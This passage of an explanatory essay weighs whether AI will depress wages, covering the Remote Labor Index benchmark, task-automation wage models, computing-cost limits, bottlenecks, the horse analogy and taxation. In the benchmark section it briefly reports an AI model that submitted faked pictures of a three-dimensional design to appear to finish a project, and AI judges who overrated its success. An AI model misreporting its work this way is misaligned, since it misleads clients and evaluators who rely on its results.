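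They also explain that the Luddites' fears did not come true in the end because the machines of the time could replace only a limited number of human activities. The good outcome required work that machines could not do, change slow enough for a new generation to train for something else, labour that stayed scarce, and workers who gained enough power to claim a share of the proceeds. AI could remove any of these conditions.

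### Is there still work that machines cannot do?

Early machines replaced strength and dexterity, but they could not reason, read, compare or make a quick decision. In 2015 Mokyr and colleagues found it "frighteningly plausible" that the effects of AI would be different from those of earlier machines, although they judged permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* describes the work that would remain for people as "our smiles" and whatever brainwork computers had not yet learned.

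Computers have since learned much of it. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents (programs that carry out a job over many steps) on 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each.

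The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent by July 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

Better models account for only part of the rise. 新智元 explains that for the July tests the organisers added a second agent that acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending bad work back. The winning model also had a budget of up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for its rivals. But an employer would not care what caused the improvement, and $150 is a quarter of the average price of a project.

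The best agent still fails at most of the projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. For now, people also have to check what AI produces, though that may change. One model in the July tests submitted faked pictures of a three-dimensional design, which a judge could detect only by opening the design itself. AI judges overrated that model's success almost threefold.

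The index covers only work that someone can deliver over the internet. Robots took over spot-welding and spray-painting in car plants long ago, but those are repetitive jobs in a place built around the machine. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, name some jobs that they expect to need people for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, and running a kindergarten class. This is a judgement that isn't based on measurement. It is safer to say that physical work must change more slowly than office work, even if robots become very capable, because companies can run new software on computers they already have but the robots still have to be built.

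### Is the change slow enough?

Hand spinning and American farming shrank over two generations or more. Retirement alone can shrink a trade by only about a quarter in ten years. If AI halved an occupation in that time, about a quarter of the original workers would have to leave before they were ready to retire, even if employers hired nobody new.

The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent took thirteen months. That is how quickly AI became able to do the work, but employers have moved much more slowly, as AT&T did when it replaced its telephone operators. AT&T had to buy and install expensive switches in every city, however, while a firm that already uses an AI model can often get a better one by changing a setting, so the old delays may not protect workers for as long.

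How many occupations AI affects at once may matter as much as how fast it improves. In the past, displaced workers did best where there was other work nearby that machines did not yet do. Today, AI can do much of the work not only of a junior programmer but also of the other office jobs a beginner might turn to. She could train as a nurse or an electrician, but that takes years, and wages in those jobs would come under pressure if enough people did the same.

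### What happens to wages as the last tasks go?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do every task people can do. In their model, machines take over increasingly complex tasks, which crowds workers into fewer tasks and lowers their pay. But owners also build more machines, which makes the output of automated tasks plentiful and the tasks that still need people more valuable. Wages depend on whether automation or the supply of machines grows faster. If human work can become more complex without limit, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they can fall well before that if automation advances faster than the supply of machines.

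A small case shows how this works. Take 100 workers, and machines that each do exactly as much as one worker at any task they can do at all. The economy needs every task, and it is fairly hard to make up for a shortage of one with more of another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If machines do a share *b* of the tasks, and there are *K* machines and *L* workers, output is

*Y* = 1 ÷ (*b*²/*K* + (1 − *b*)²/*L*).

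The wage is the output one more worker would add, (*Y*(1 − *b*)/*L*)². If there are too few human tasks for the number of workers, some workers do machines' tasks. Output is then *K* + *L*, and the wage is 1, the same as the output one more machine would add.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 900 | 360 | 3.24 | 90% |
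| 75% | 900 | 800 | 4 | 50% |
| 90% | 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 8,100 | 5,000 | 25 | 50% |
| 100% | 8,100 | 8,200 | 1 | 1% |

By the third row, automation has made workers four times better off. In the fourth, machines can do more tasks but their number stays the same, and workers lose all they had gained, although output rises by a quarter. This resembles Allen's explanation of Engels' pause, in which wages did not rise until enough capital had accumulated. Once there are nine times as many machines, the wage reaches 25. When machines can also do the last tenth of the tasks, output rises by 64 per cent and the wage falls by 96 per cent, because an employer can now replace any worker with a machine.

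The example leaves out new tasks and improvements in people's skills, so it is not a forecast. But it shows why a long rise in wages is weak evidence about what comes at the end. Someone living through the period in the first five rows would have seen one bad spell followed by the highest pay in history, and could easily have concluded that automation always benefits workers.

### Pay tied to the cost of computing

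Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks more closely at the last row. He assumes that computers can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or feeding people, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, which he suggests might include hospitality and the arts, can stay the same size while everything else grows.

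In this economy computers eventually do all of the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. In the simplest case, total output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the supply of computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to copy everybody's work, and *A* is what one unit of computing produces. Suppose that a unit produces $500 a year and that copying one worker takes 100 units. She earns $50,000. With 100 such workers, *H* is 10,000. If *Q* is also 10,000, output is $10 million and workers get half of it. If *Q* grows to 990,000, output is $500 million, each worker still earns $50,000, and the labour share is 1 per cent.

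If engineers found a way to copy her job with 20 units of computing, while other jobs still took as much as before, her pay would fall to about $10,000. If every job took a fifth as much computing to copy, pay would not change, since each unit of computing would also produce five times as much. When Restrepo adds AI that does science to his model, better technology makes both computers and people more productive. His equations imply that wages then grow, but always more slowly than output.

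Supplementary work does not stop the labour share from falling, even if people keep all of it. If singers or waiters began to earn more than it would cost to have computers do their work, someone would automate it. People keep such jobs only because the pay is too low for automation to save money.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. The proof is sound if computing power and human skill are the only scarce things, but that is a demanding assumption. A real zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the data centres for them, though he thinks AGI would increase the supply of these too. The proof also compares wages with those in an economy that has no computers at all, which is the first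 row of the table above, where the wage is 1. A wage of 1 in the last row would therefore satisfy the theorem, even for someone whose wage had fallen from 25.

How automation affects workers depends on what limits it. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over jobs gradually and total wages keep rising. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is software, each breakthrough affects a whole occupation at once, and workers' pay falls suddenly when AI can do the last of their tasks that only people could do.

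Labour is still scarce by this measure. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations a second, and puts the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match the three billion or more people who work, computing capacity would have to grow at least 30,000-fold and perhaps three million-fold, which would take 15 to 22 years if it doubled every year. But nobody knows how much computing power it takes to do a person's job. A pocket calculator does the work of a roomful of clerks with far less computing power than a brain, so many jobs could be automated much sooner.

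### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti give the best argument for expecting slow change. In their model, as in the table, the economy is like a chain, and having an unlimited supply of one link does little good if another is weak. Suppose AI did some tasks infinitely well and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is *σ*, output is multiplied by

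(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*)).

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with *σ* at 0.5, doing all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by only 2 per cent. They then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP:

| Elasticity between tasks | Rise in GDP if a third of it becomes limitless |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% (the paper prints 18%) |
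| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

They prefer 0.3. As the table shows, a good deal depends on that choice.

They also simulate the future. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and income in the simulation becomes infinite shortly before 2060. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links have gone.

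In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers' eventual share of income depends on how many tasks machines can't do. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero, because machine-made output becomes almost free while human work stays scarce. If machines can do every task, capital's share rises to 100 per cent. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital gets about 36 per cent. In the simulation based on the past record of business, growth and income are almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to the record since 1950, but they had to choose the long-run assumption themselves because that record doesn't show which one is right.

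Their estimates for the past are also shaky. To measure how fast automation had spread, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, year by year. They call this approach "heroic". By their main estimate, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

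Jones and Tonetti agree with Restrepo that bottlenecks matter, but disagree with him over whether computers will ever clear all of them. For the record to carry over, people would have to keep some work that everyone else's prosperity depends on, not just some work they do well.

### Could people go the way of horses?

The economist Wassily Leontief argued in 1983 that human labour would lose its importance in production, as horses had when tractors replaced them. According to Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the steam engine was introduced. Railways had replaced horses on long journeys, but they also brought more goods to the stations, and horses carted those goods through the streets. After motor vehicles arrived, the number of working horses fell to fewer than two million by 1924.

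The employment of horses rose during the nineteenth century despite new technology. A horse-dealer who predicted from this record in 1900 that it would keep rising would have been wrong, because engines had until then replaced only part of what horses did.

The example also shows that comparative advantage, which means being relatively better at one thing than another, does not determine the level of pay. Mokyr and colleagues give a common reply, that machines cannot have a comparative advantage in everything, so most workers will still have useful tasks. It is true by arithmetic that everyone has a comparative advantage, including horses. But Clark notes that the wage at which every horse could have kept its job was too low to pay for its feed. If a horse's hauling is worth 10 pence a day and its oats cost 15, its owner will not keep it, even though it can still do useful work.

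Unlike horses, people can own the machines, which is one difference that could change the outcome. A household that earns $57,000 from work and $3,000 from savings could lose all its pay and be no worse off if its savings came to earn twenty times as much, and in some of these models they would. A household without savings would get nothing. Most families live mainly on their wages, so ownership protects them only if it spreads before wages fall. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns.

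People can also vote for such measures, but British workers won the vote and legal unions when employers and the state needed their labour. A strike works because the employer cannot carry on without the strikers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compare a government funded by taxes on AI with one that is funded by oil and can neglect its citizens. They overstate the case by claiming that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Such states more clearly lack the need to bargain with taxpayers.

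A fall in labour's share of income would lower the maximum that governments can raise by taxing pay. Irwin and colleagues calculate this limit with a formula from Korinek and Lee Lockwood, *l* ÷ (1 + *εl*) of GDP, where *l* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people cut back taxable work when the tax rises. With *ε* at 1, a fall in labour's share from 60 to 10 per cent lowers the limit from 38 per cent of GDP to 9. Governments would have to tax consumption or capital instead. Irwin and colleagues favour a tax on the use of AI models, charged where the customer is, so that countries without AI companies would collect some of it too.

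Lastly, unlike horses, human workers may keep some jobs because customers want people to serve them. If customers always spent a fifth of their income on human teachers, nurses and musicians, labour's share of income could never fall below a fifth, and wages would grow with the economy. Restrepo doubts that the preference would hold. He imagines a perfect AI therapist that is always available and never tires, and asks who would insist on a human one. Some people would, and many more would rather watch a human footballer than a robot. No one knows whether such preferences would account for a fifth of spending or a fiftieth, so economists using these models have to assume a figure.

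### Where the economists part

Mokyr is the most hopeful about work itself, though in 2015 he and his co-authors thought some workers might need part of their income from the state. They could even imagine an economy in which only people who wanted to work did so. Korinek takes full automation seriously and has worked out how governments could raise money after it.

Daron Acemoglu has expected much less from the technology. His *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), as Jones and Tonetti report, put its contribution to productivity growth at under 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 percentage points. Both estimates predate the agents that can finish a large share of freelance projects, so both are probably too low. A small effect on productivity would not reassure Acemoglu, because he thinks machines that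 displace people without saving much are the worst for wages.

In a recent model by David Autor and Kausik, twelve rich countries have not yet reached the point beyond which automation lowers pay. Autor and Korinek therefore disagree less about the theory than about how close we are to that point. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, relies on what has happened so far, and her group has found no sign that AI is disrupting American employment as a whole. This finding is compatible with any of the other views, which concern what AI will do once it is better and more widely used.

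Economists in general are less dismissive than they used to be. Schneider and Vipond cite a poll in which 35 to 40 per cent of leading economists agreed that AI would increase long-term unemployment. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI companies disagree mainly about bottlenecks, with economists expecting the remaining human tasks to hold growth back for a long time and the companies expecting AI to take over those tasks too.

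Trends in pay could show which view is right before automation is complete. If human bottlenecks are holding the economy back, then as AI makes office work cheap, pay should climb quickly for electricians, nurses and others whose work it cannot do, and draw more people into those jobs. If AI is instead crowding workers into a shrinking set of tasks, pay in those jobs should stagnate or fall as newcomers arrive, even while output per worker grows fast. In the worked example, machines could do the same nine-tenths of the tasks in both cases, but the wage was 25 in one and 1 in the other because the number of machines differed.
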